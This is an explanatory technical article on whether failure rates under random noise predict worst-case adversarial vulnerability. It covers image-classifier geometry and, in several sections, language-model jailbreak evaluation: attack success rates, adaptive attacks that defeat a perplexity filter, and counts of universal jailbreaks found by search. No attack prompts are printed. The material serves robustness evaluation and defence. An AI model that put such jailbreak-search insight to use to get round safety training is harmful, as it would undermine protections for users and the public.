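# Does sensitivity to random perturbation predict worst-case jailbreak vulnerability?

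## What do noise tests and attacks measure?

Machine-learning models sometimes fail on inputs that differ only slightly from inputs they handle well. Engineers look for these failures with noise tests and optimised attacks. In a noise test, they apply random perturbations, which are changes drawn from a fixed distribution without regard to how the model responds, and count the failures. In an optimised attack, they use feedback from the model, such as its gradients, scores or replies, to search for a harmful change. A noise test takes little effort or skill. An attack takes more effort but comes closer to what a determined adversary would do. If noise tests predicted the results of attacks, evaluators could avoid much of that effort. The question of whether they do first arose for image classifiers. For language models, the failure of interest is a jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-trained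 model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

### Decision boundaries and the size of a change

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel, so each picture is a point in a space with many thousands of dimensions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's label changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows an example in which a small perturbation moves a photograph of a whale across this boundary, so that the classifier labels it "turtle".

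Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The l2 norm is straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, so in an image, a limit of ε under this norm means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. Two perturbations with the same l2 size can have very different l-infinity sizes. Changing 10,000 numbers by 0.01 each gives an l2 size of 1 and an l-infinity size of 0.01, while changing a single number by 1 gives a size of 1 under both norms.

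A size limit is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what they may see and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace the whale with a real turtle.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

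Developers use refusal training to teach language models to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak gets around that training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes jailbreaking as the design of prompts that elicit objectionable content. In text, the size of a change is usually the number of characters or tokens (the word fragments a model reads) replaced or added. Many jailbreaks rewrite the entire request, and there is no natural way to measure the size of that change.

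Failure is also harder to recognise than a wrong label. A judge, either a person or another classifier, has to decide whether a reply counts as compliance, and judges make mistakes at different rates for different models. Results are usually summarised as the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains compliance within a stated budget. This rate depends heavily on the budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try. Over 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 98%, so two evaluators could honestly report 1% and 98% for the same model and request.

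### Three quantities for one input

Take an input x, its correct label y and a classifier f that labels x correctly.

The noise failure rate is the probability that a random perturbation makes the model fail:

p(x) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ drawn from a fixed distribution.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed this probability as a measure of robustness in its own right. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its complement, 1 − p(x), as "probabilistic robustness". For a language model, the condition in the brackets becomes "the judge marks the reply as compliance".

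The distance to the nearest failure is the size of the smallest change that makes the model fail:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Worst-case robustness within a limit ε means that no allowed change causes a failure, that is, d(x) > ε.

Local sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. One precise measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The local version considers only inputs near a given input x. For a smooth score, with input changes measured in the l2 norm, the length of the gradient at x measures sensitivity at that point.

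A classifier with two input numbers shows how local sensitivity, distance to the boundary and failure rate under noise are related. Its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and it answers "yes" when the score is positive. At the input (2, 1), the score is 10. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so the local sensitivity is 5, meaning that the score changes by at most 5 for each unit the input moves. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6), at a distance of 10/5 = 2. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate gives the score a standard deviation of 5. The answer changes if the score drops by at least two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time.

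Doubling both weights raises the score to 20 and the local sensitivity to 10, but the boundary, the distance and the noise failure rate stay the same. Working out the distance therefore requires knowing both the sensitivity and the margin, which is how far the score is from switching. Real networks have curved boundaries and far more dimensions, and the gap between a typical random direction and the worst direction grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

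### What each measurement costs

Estimating a noise failure rate takes one run of the model per trial. A few hundred or a few thousand trials are enough for common failures, but rare failures need far more. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An evaluator who sees no failures in N independent trials can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Webb and colleagues reduce the computation needed with a method that moves samples towards failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. If the method finds no failure, the result is still only a statistical estimate.

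Of the three, local sensitivity often takes the least compute to measure. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and requires access to its internals. Finding the largest sensitivity in a neighbourhood is much harder because it is itself a worst-case search.

The distance to the nearest failure takes the most computation to measure. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow, and researchers search for small harmful changes instead. A weak search can overestimate the distance. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their iterative search, which took 0.8 seconds per image, with a one-step gradient attack that took 0.08 seconds. The iterative search found perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's length as a vector, while the one-step attack gave 4.7%, about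 25 times as much. Part of that gap arose because the one-step attack used the same step size for every image, large enough to make 90% of them fail, but anyone relying on it would still have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

A successful attack proves that a failure exists within the distance the attacker used. If an attack is unsuccessful, either there is no failure within the distance limit or the search missed it. Measured attack success is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability.

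Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, illustrate how loose that bound can be. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, behind a filter that screens out improbable-looking prompts. Their attack had full access to the system and searched over added text. It succeeded on 99.3% of 50 harmful requests with 500 search steps, and on 88% with 100 steps. When they left the filter out of the 100-step search, success fell to 8%, even though the model and filter under attack were the same. That last attack was not adaptive, meaning that its design ignored the defence it faced.

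Evaluators can at least check whether an attack is too weak to be informative. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying a defence so that it is certain to be vulnerable, then running the original attack on it. If the attack fails against the modified defence, its failure against the real one is weak evidence of robustness. Even if the attack passes this check, the real defence may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has tried.

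### Three meanings of "predict"

A proxy is an easy measurement used in place of a harder one. When someone claims that noise sensitivity predicts jailbreak vulnerability, they may mean that it can be used to estimate the level of worst-case risk. For example, a noise failure rate of 1% would correspond to some known attack success rate. They may mean only that it ranks models or prompts correctly by vulnerability. Or they may mean that if a noise test finds no failures, no attack will succeed.

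Using noise sensitivity to rank models by worst-case vulnerability requires the least evidence, because the two measurements only need to rise together. Predicting the level of vulnerability requires a stable conversion between them. Ruling out failure requires a guarantee that covers every allowed change. The invented figures below, for four models, show how much these claims can differ.

| Model | Failures in 1,000 noise trials | Noise failure rate | Attack success rate |
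|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0.0% | 35% |
| B | 2 | 0.2% | 60% |
| C | 10 | 1.0% | 80% |
| D | 40 | 4.0% | 97% |

The noise test ranks the four models in the same order as the attack, so the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, is 1, its maximum. But the noise test understates the risk of every model, and no single multiplier corrects it. The attack rate is 300 times the noise rate for B, 80 times for C and about 24 times for D. Model A never fails under noise, yet the attack succeeds on 35% of requests. An evaluator could use the noise test to pick the safest of the four models, but would be badly misled if they used it to decide whether A was safe to release.

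Something close to this has happened with real systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks by combining known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced tester. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (6.3% of the combinations tried) and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.8%). Guided search found 385 for Grok (77%) and 231 for Gemini (46%). Grok was the weaker model under both methods, and the two methods' success rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings of model and domain.

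This is encouraging for ranking, but it is only indirect evidence about noise. The random combinations used techniques already known to help attackers, which are very different from random typing errors. Neither set adapted to the model's replies, and the ten pairings come from only two models.

Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Timm and colleagues say this does not guarantee security. They estimate with 95% confidence that an attacker using their random search would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak in a given domain, if one exists. Mathematical certification can rule out failures, but so far only for small changes to the input. Chen and colleagues averaged the decisions of a safety detector built on GPT-4o over random changes to the input, and certified the resulting detector against changes to about two tokens on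 average.

### Models, prompts and defences

A correlation also depends on what the evaluator compares. In a comparison across models, each model supplies one noise result and one attack result. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) works across models, inferring a new model's attack success rate from a set of models whose rates are known.

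Even if noise tests predict which models are most vulnerable to attack, they may not predict which requests are most at risk for a given model. Suppose that heavier refusal training makes a model better at resisting both noise and attacks on every request. Noise tests would then rank the models well, even if the requests on which each model failed under noise were no more open to attack than the rest. Averages can hide differences between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models while varying the temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are. Average success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as temperature rose, more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, and the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries increased.

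An evaluator can compare the same model before and after a defence is added to see whether the defence has reduced worst-case risk. This is probably the hardest comparison to trust, because a defence can interfere with the measurement. Some defences randomly alter a prompt before it reaches the model. Chen and colleagues measured robustness of 62% to 88% for three of these defences, but consider the figures misleadingly high because the randomness makes failures harder for an attacker to find without removing them.

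### Why evaluators want a proxy

Some attacks are fast and cheap. Robey reported in 2024 that one automated method needed on average 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a jailbreak. For a weakly defended model, there is little reason to use a proxy when the attack itself costs so little. Stronger models can take much longer to attack. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested.

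Running all 1,500 combinations from the leaderboard on all 360 harmful requests and four models would have taken more than two million conversations. Timm and colleagues judged this too expensive, so they screened each combination on eight requests per domain and tested only the promising combinations further. Like a noise test, their screen is a proxy, but it uses real jailbreak attempts.

Attack results also depend on the attacker's skill. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker as much as a resistant target. A noise test with a fixed distribution and a fixed judge does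 not have this problem. General capability may be even easier to measure, but it is not a dependable proxy for resistance. It tracked resistance closely for most targets in the pairings, but Davies found only a weak relation (R² = 0.097) in the UK institute's work.

Finally, testing has to be repeated for each new version of a model. When Timm and colleagues retested Grok after the move from version 4.3 to 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance fell from ten to none for biology, but was similar or larger in the other four domains. Automated tests make this repetition practical, but developers can end up tuning a model to them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a system for blocking jailbreaks, warns that relying on synthetic benchmarks alone can lead to overfitting, and recommends regular attacks by human testers as well.

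## Why can a classifier resist noise but not a tiny chosen change?

An attacker can point an entire change in the direction that reaches the decision boundary soonest. A random perturbation spreads its length over all directions, so in a picture with thousands of pixels, very little of it points towards the boundary. If the boundary is flat, geometry tells us exactly how much larger a random change must be than a chosen one to cross it. If the boundary bends gently, the same calculation is approximate. The shape of the boundary also determines whether a noise test will correctly rank models by their vulnerability to chosen changes.

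### The gap for a flat boundary

Suppose an input lies at distance r from a flat boundary. The shortest way across it is along the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, so an attacker who knows the normal needs a change of length r.

A random perturbation of length t usually doesn't point straight at the boundary. If a fraction c of its length lies along the normal, it moves the input a distance tc towards the boundary. The input starts a distance r from the boundary, so the perturbation needs length t = r/c to reach it.

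The typical size of c follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Describe the direction by d components, one for each dimension, with the first component measured along the normal. Their squares add up to 1. A random direction favours no component over another, so each square is 1/d on average, and c is typically about 1/√d. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never cross it. For the other half, the length needed is roughly

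t ≈ r√d.

Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often read pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The square root of that is about 388. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 1 and the boundary lies at distance 1. An attacker who spreads the change evenly alters each number by about 0.0026, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Random noise of length 388 alters each number by about 1, the full range from black to white. Random noise of length 10, ten times the attacker's, would cross the boundary less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries.

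Adding up the effects of single pixels gives the same factor. Suppose every pixel has equal weight in the classifier's score. The attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change to lower the score, so all d effects add up to a total proportional to d. Under noise the signs are random, so most of the effects cancel and the total is proportional to √d.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the result for linear classifiers. They measured noise tolerance as the greatest length at which no more than a chosen share of random perturbations changes the label. For a share of 1%, they showed that this length is between 0.31 and 1.07 times r√d. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest harmful change they could find had an average length of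 0.08, while noise had to reach 0.97. The ratio is 12, as expected for a flat boundary and images of 784 pixels.

Fawzi and colleagues use a simple example to show why the boundary can lie so close to the input, which the √d factor does not explain. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter all over. A linear classifier cannot use the direction of the line, but it can add up the brightness and label every image correctly. For images of 50 by 50 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.002, a chosen change of length 0.1 is enough to flip the label. Noise has to be at least 15 times as long to change more than 1% of labels. The boundary is close because the classifier relies on a brightness difference so small that an attacker can erase it almost invisibly.

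### Changes that are only partly random

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attackers who can search only part of the space. They drew m directions at random and looked for the smallest harmful change that combined those directions alone. They called this the semi-random regime. On average, a fraction m/d of the normal's squared length falls within the m directions, so the attacker needs a change of about

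r√(d/m).

This ratio falls from √d, the value for pure noise, when the attacker can search one direction to 1, the value for the full attack, when the attacker can search all d. An attacker who can search a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only 10 times as long as the best one, compared with about 400 times for noise on an ImageNet-sized picture. In one demonstration, researchers changed a photograph's label using only shifted and resized copies of three short words, at an intensity too low to see. An evaluator who relies on pure noise would therefore underestimate even a severely restricted attacker.

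### When the boundary bends

The boundaries of neural networks are not perfectly flat. To measure how much they bend, Fawzi and colleagues fit balls against the boundary from either side, each as large as possible without crossing it. The radius R of the smallest of these balls describes the sharpest bend, and the curvature is 1/R. Their 2016 theorem says that the √(d/m) rule still holds, to within a constant factor and with high probability, if

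r/R ≤ (0.2/ζ)(m/d).

Here ζ is a number close to 1 when m is large and much greater when m is small. The important quantity is how sharply the boundary bends relative to its distance from the input. If an attacker searches 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least about 500 times r. For a single random direction in an ImageNet-sized picture, R must be more than 750,000 times r. The requirement is so strict because a random perturbation moves far sideways before it reaches the boundary, and even a slight bend adds up over that distance.

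The researchers tested the rule with LeNet on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures, and with VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For each combination of network and dataset, they averaged the ratio of measured to predicted length over 1,000 inputs, using a new random set of directions for each input. Every average fell between 1.00 and 1.10. The smallest m/d they tested was 1/100, which leaves the attacker about 1,500 directions to search on an ImageNet network, so they did not test purely random directions. Their curvature estimates, taken from two-dimensional slices through the boundary, met the theorem's condition only down to an m/d of about 1/1,000.

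In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) increased the noise until 1.5% of random perturbations changed the label. They set one constant in their formula using a linear digit classifier, then used it to predict the noise tolerance of VGG-19 on 200 photographs. The predictions were accurate for every kind of noise they tried. For l2 noise, the formula gives a tolerance of about half of r√d, where r is the distance to the boundary and d is the number of input dimensions. For an ImageNet-sized picture, that is roughly 200 times the distance to the boundary.

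They also predicted how coarsely the pixel values in VGG-19's input pictures could be rounded before the label changed. Most pictures kept their label when reduced to 3 bits, which visibly damages a photograph. The rule was less exact for noise that fell only on nearly white pixels. The predicted tolerance was between half and twice r√d, but some pictures with many white pixels tolerated more noise than that, perhaps because white backgrounds influence the classifier's decision.

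These experiments use the distance an attack finds to predict the effect of noise, but an evaluator with a noise test needs to predict that distance from the effect of noise. The networks tested are also outdated. The geometry still applies to newer networks because it depends on the number of dimensions and the shape of the boundary, not on a network's inner workings.

### When noise ranks models correctly

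The factor √d is the same for every model that reads inputs of the same size. If all the models in a comparison have flat boundaries, a model whose boundary is twice as far away tolerates twice as much noise. A noise test then ranks the models correctly, but treating noise tolerance as attack tolerance would overestimate safety by a factor of hundreds. An evaluator who knows the factor could also convert a noise failure rate into a distance to the boundary.

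In the 2015 digit experiment, Fawzi and colleagues tested the linear classifier alongside two with curved boundaries, based on second- and third-degree polynomials. The average distance to the nearest failure they could find rose from 0.08 for the linear classifier to 0.19 and 0.24 for the curved ones, and noise tolerance rose from 0.97 to 2.15 and 2.51. Noise tolerance was about 10 to 12 times that distance for all three. These are only three classifiers on an easy task, but they show that both measures can rank classifiers in the same order even when some boundaries are curved.

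Flat boundaries guarantee a common factor between the sizes of noise and attack needed to change the output only under the l2 norm. Under the l-infinity norm, the factor also depends on how a model spreads its weights. Franceschi and colleagues point out that if a linear classifier uses only one pixel, noise and attacks need the same maximum change, so the factor is 1. If the classifier weights 10,000 pixels equally, the factor is around 100. Two models with equal worst-case robustness in this norm can therefore give very different results under noise.

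Differences in curvature can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take inputs of 10,000 numbers, so √d is 100. Model A's boundary is flat, while Model B's curves around the input as part of a sphere with a radius of 1,000. In the table, a typical direction is one whose component towards the nearest part of the boundary is a hundredth of its length.

| Model | Distance to the nearest failure | Length needed in a typical random direction | Failures under noise of length 60 |
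|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, flat | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| B, curved around the input | 2 | 54 | 37% |

An attacker needs a change twice as large to defeat B, so B is more robust. But A would look better on a noise test, because B fails about eight times as often. B's boundary is a sphere whose radius is 500 times its distance from the input, so it looks almost flat near the input. Over a sideways distance of 60, however, the sphere curves inwards by 1.8, which closes most of the gap of 2 between the input and the boundary.

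If the boundary bends the other way, random noise may almost never find a failure. Suppose the harmful inputs fill a ball of radius 1,000 whose nearest point is at distance 1 from the input. The attacker's task is exactly as easy as it was for A, but only about four random directions in a million meet the ball, no matter how long the perturbation is.

How much this matters in practice depends on how much the curvature of the decision boundary varies between real models. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacked images, both moved boundaries away from the inputs and flattened them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, adds that penalising curvature directly made networks about as robust as adversarial training did, and that defences which average decisions over random noise also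 reduce curvature. Curvature matters to attackers too, as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that treating the boundary as flat could not fully explain why a single small change can fool a network on many different images.

The most recent measurements give some reason for optimism about ranking. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured boundaries around CIFAR-10 pictures for two sizes of ResNet, a common type of image network. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or accuracy did. Adversarial training again produced flatter and more distant boundaries. But curvature differed less between ordinary and adversarially trained networks in random directions, which a noise test samples, than in directions found by an attack. At each point, the boundary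 also bent towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. A random direction mixes these bends, so they partly cancel.

Paiton and colleagues did not check whether noise ranks networks correctly. Their results suggest that comparing models trained in the same way is safer than comparing an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one, since those differ in both distance and curvature.

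### Classifiers that look stable

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model can appear safe in every random test and still be easy to attack. In its simplest example, the two classes are points drawn evenly from two balls of radius 1, with centres 0.1 apart and a flat boundary halfway between. Although the balls overlap almost completely, in many dimensions nearly every point lies about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. The classifier is therefore almost perfectly accurate, but a chosen change slightly longer than 0.05 makes it misclassify almost any point. For inputs the size of a 256 by 256 colour picture, the paper's theorem puts the chance of failure at no more than about two in a billion for random perturbations of length up to 2.5, which is fifty times the distance to the boundary.

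The noise test misses the danger because of the small gap of 0.05 between the classes. In a variant with no gap, noise often changed the label, and adding dimensions made little difference. A noise test can therefore find inputs almost exactly on the boundary but miss inputs only slightly further away.

Sutton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 45 small networks, one for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10. They moved each picture along the gradient and recorded the shortest tested length that changed the network's label. Depending on the network, this attack changed the label of between 70% and 99.8% of the test pictures that the network had labelled correctly. For each picture whose label changed, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the attack's length. The table gives the share of these pictures that the network mislabelled at least once under random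 perturbation, from the least to the most affected network.

| Length of noise relative to the attack | Pictures with at least one failure in 2,000 trials |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0–0.3% |
| 2 | 0–1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1–17% |
| 10 | 5–59% |

Random noise of the same length as the attack caused almost no failures. Even at five times that length, it usually caused failures in fewer than 5% of pictures. A picture counted as a failure if any of its 2,000 perturbations succeeded, so the failure rate per trial was even lower. At ten times the attack's length, one photograph of a cat failed in 83 trials, about 4%, and one of an aeroplane failed in 4.

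These networks still failed more often than they would have with a flat boundary at the distance the attack found. CIFAR-10 pictures contain 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. A random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary would cross it only once or twice in 100 million tries. The attack followed a single gradient direction, so it may have missed nearer failures and overstated the distance. For the cat, a flat boundary at less than a third of that distance would account for the result. A curved boundary could also explain it, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

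The researchers also tried adding noise during training for nine of the 45 pairs. At the strongest setting, which could change each number by as much as its full range, test accuracy fell by between 5 and 21 percentage points. The attack still fooled the networks on between 62% and 99% of the test pictures they had labelled correctly. The average length of a successful attack increased for six of the nine pairs, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Sutton and colleagues caution that even the increases may come from the loss of accuracy, because the pictures closest to the boundary are the most likely to be mislabelled, which removes them from the average.

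## What does a failure rate under noise say about the nearest failure?

A noise test measures how often a model fails, but an evaluator usually wants to know how close the nearest failure is. If the decision boundary is flat, the failure rate determines that distance exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued from this that it should not be surprising when attacks find failures very close to ordinary pictures, because image classifiers' failure rates under noise already suggest that failures that close exist.

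### Converting a failure rate into a distance

Suppose an evaluator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an input that lies at distance r from a flat boundary. Only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. That component is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the input has, and the model fails when it exceeds r. The noise failure rate is therefore p = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

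r = −σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The formula has a minus sign because Φ⁻¹(p) is negative whenever p is below one half. The two-input classifier from the first section failed about 2.3% of the time under noise with σ = 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.023) is about −2, the formula gives the correct distance of 2.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the nearest failure is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original, which is more than 20 times as far. With only three input numbers, a typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest failure.

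The distance to the nearest failure changes slowly as failures become rarer. A failure rate of 1% puts a flat boundary 2.33σ away, and a rate of one in a million puts it 4.75σ away. Making failures 10,000 times rarer therefore only about doubles the distance an attacker must cover. For noise with σ = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that the failure rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ for the nearest failure to be at a distance of more than 5. But even a rough estimate of the failure rate gives a fair estimate of the distance. Mistaking a rate of 0.1% for 1% makes the estimate only about 25% too short.

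### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy pictures and one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed. They then looked for the nearest failure with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient while staying within a size limit.

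Most results were close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with failures further away than the formula predicts. Each plotted point is the median of 50 images, which hides differences between them and makes the fit look a little better than it is. The attack also searched only up to a distance of 1, and it may have missed closer failures.

The formula can predict the distance to one wrong label from how often noise produces that label, but a different wrong label may be nearer. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network label 0.1% of copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary of the poodle label is flat, the formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189, so the prediction was about 30% too high. But an attack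 that could produce any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

For most of the networks tested, the noise failure rate nonetheless predicted the actual distance to the nearest failure reasonably well, not just how distances ranked. This need not hold for a network whose boundary has a different shape.

### Failures close to the noisy copies

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies a conclusion that holds for every shape of boundary. Of all the regions that Gaussian noise hits with a given probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least probability when it expands by a fixed distance. Similarly, of all fields with a given area, a round one has the shortest edge, so adding a narrow strip around the edge adds the least area.

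Suppose noise hits the failure region with probability p, and expand the region to include every point within ε of a failure. The inequality guarantees that noise hits the expanded region with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

This reaches one half when ε = −σ Φ⁻¹(p), the same expression as before, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of a failure. In the CIFAR-10 example, at least half would be within 0.23 of a failure, even though the classifier labels 99% of them correctly.

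Ford and colleagues compared this limit with measurements from five networks. They used an attack to estimate the median distance from noisy copies of each picture to the nearest failure. The medians were close to the largest values the inequality allows. Only a half-space reaches the limit, so the failure regions of these networks look roughly like half-spaces when viewed from the noisy copies.

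The inequality does not apply to the distance from the clean input to the nearest failure. Suppose a classifier fails on every input more than 5.71 from a clean CIFAR-10 picture and on none closer. Noise with σ = 0.1 nearly always has a length close to 5.54, but about 1% of noisy copies are more than 5.71 away, so the failure rate is again 1%. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from a failure, as the inequality requires, but the clean picture is 5.71 away, about 25 times as far as the flat-boundary formula predicts.

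The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure. If failures under noise are frequent, there must be failures close to the noisy copies. If they are rare, the limit is large, but the nearest failure may be at any distance below it.

### When a noise test finds no failures

If a model fails on a fraction p of noisy copies, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n, the 95% confidence limit from the first section. The table shows this limit and the distance it would imply if the boundary were flat.

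| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Shortest plausible distance to a flat boundary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 1.9σ |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.4σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 4.5σ |

The last column can be badly wrong if the boundary isn't flat. For example, a classifier might fail only when 25 particular numbers in the input all rise by at least 0.01. An attacker can do this with a change of length 0.01 × √25, or 0.05. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises each number enough about 46% of the time, but raises all 25 enough at once only about four times in a billion. A test with a million trials would have a 0.4% chance of finding a failure. Even with the exact failure rate, the formula would put the nearest failure at 0.58, more than ten times too far away.

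*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first released as "Adversarial Spheres") reports much the same result in trained networks. The inputs were random points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network had to decide which sphere each point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they could find was on average only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

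This test drew new inputs at random instead of perturbing an existing one, but it has the same sampling limit. Twenty million correct answers are consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5 in ten million.

Another of their networks had a simpler design, and its boundary was an ellipsoid that they could describe exactly. It classifies every point correctly only if each of 500 coefficients, one for each axis, is within a certain range. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. The network was still right on all 20 million random test points, and the researchers estimated its error rate at about one in 10²⁰. A random point combines all the axes, so the effects of the bad coefficients average out. An attacker can avoid this averaging by moving a point towards a single axis whose coefficient is out of range.

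Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for the spheres that holds for any model. If a classifier has accuracy a on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(a)/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, that average distance is at most about 0.10. The three network designs they measured were all close to the limit. They concluded that moving errors much further away on this task requires making far fewer of them.

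The ellipsoid network reached a perfect solution, with no errors, when it trained on fresh points throughout instead of a fixed set of one million. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack.

The limit for spheres probably does not carry over to photographs. Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They constructed an error region that contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The arrangement of the digits therefore allows a classifier with a similar error rate to be much more robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the result for spheres as a warning about high-dimensional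 geometry that probably does not explain attacks on real images by itself.

### Turning a noise test into a guarantee

A noise test can support a real guarantee if the developer changes the classifier. In randomised smoothing, a new classifier g labels an input by adding Gaussian noise to it many times, running the original classifier f on each noisy copy and returning the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above one half, g gives the same label to every input within an l2 distance of

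R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If the winning label is correct, 1 − p_A is the noise failure rate and R is the distance from the flat-boundary formula. An attacker who moves the input also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes the winning label can lose. Cohen and colleagues showed that it loses the most when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so the boundary that the formula assumed is the worst case here. Even then, after a change of length t, f still assigns the label to a noisy copy with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), which is above one half as long as t is less than R.

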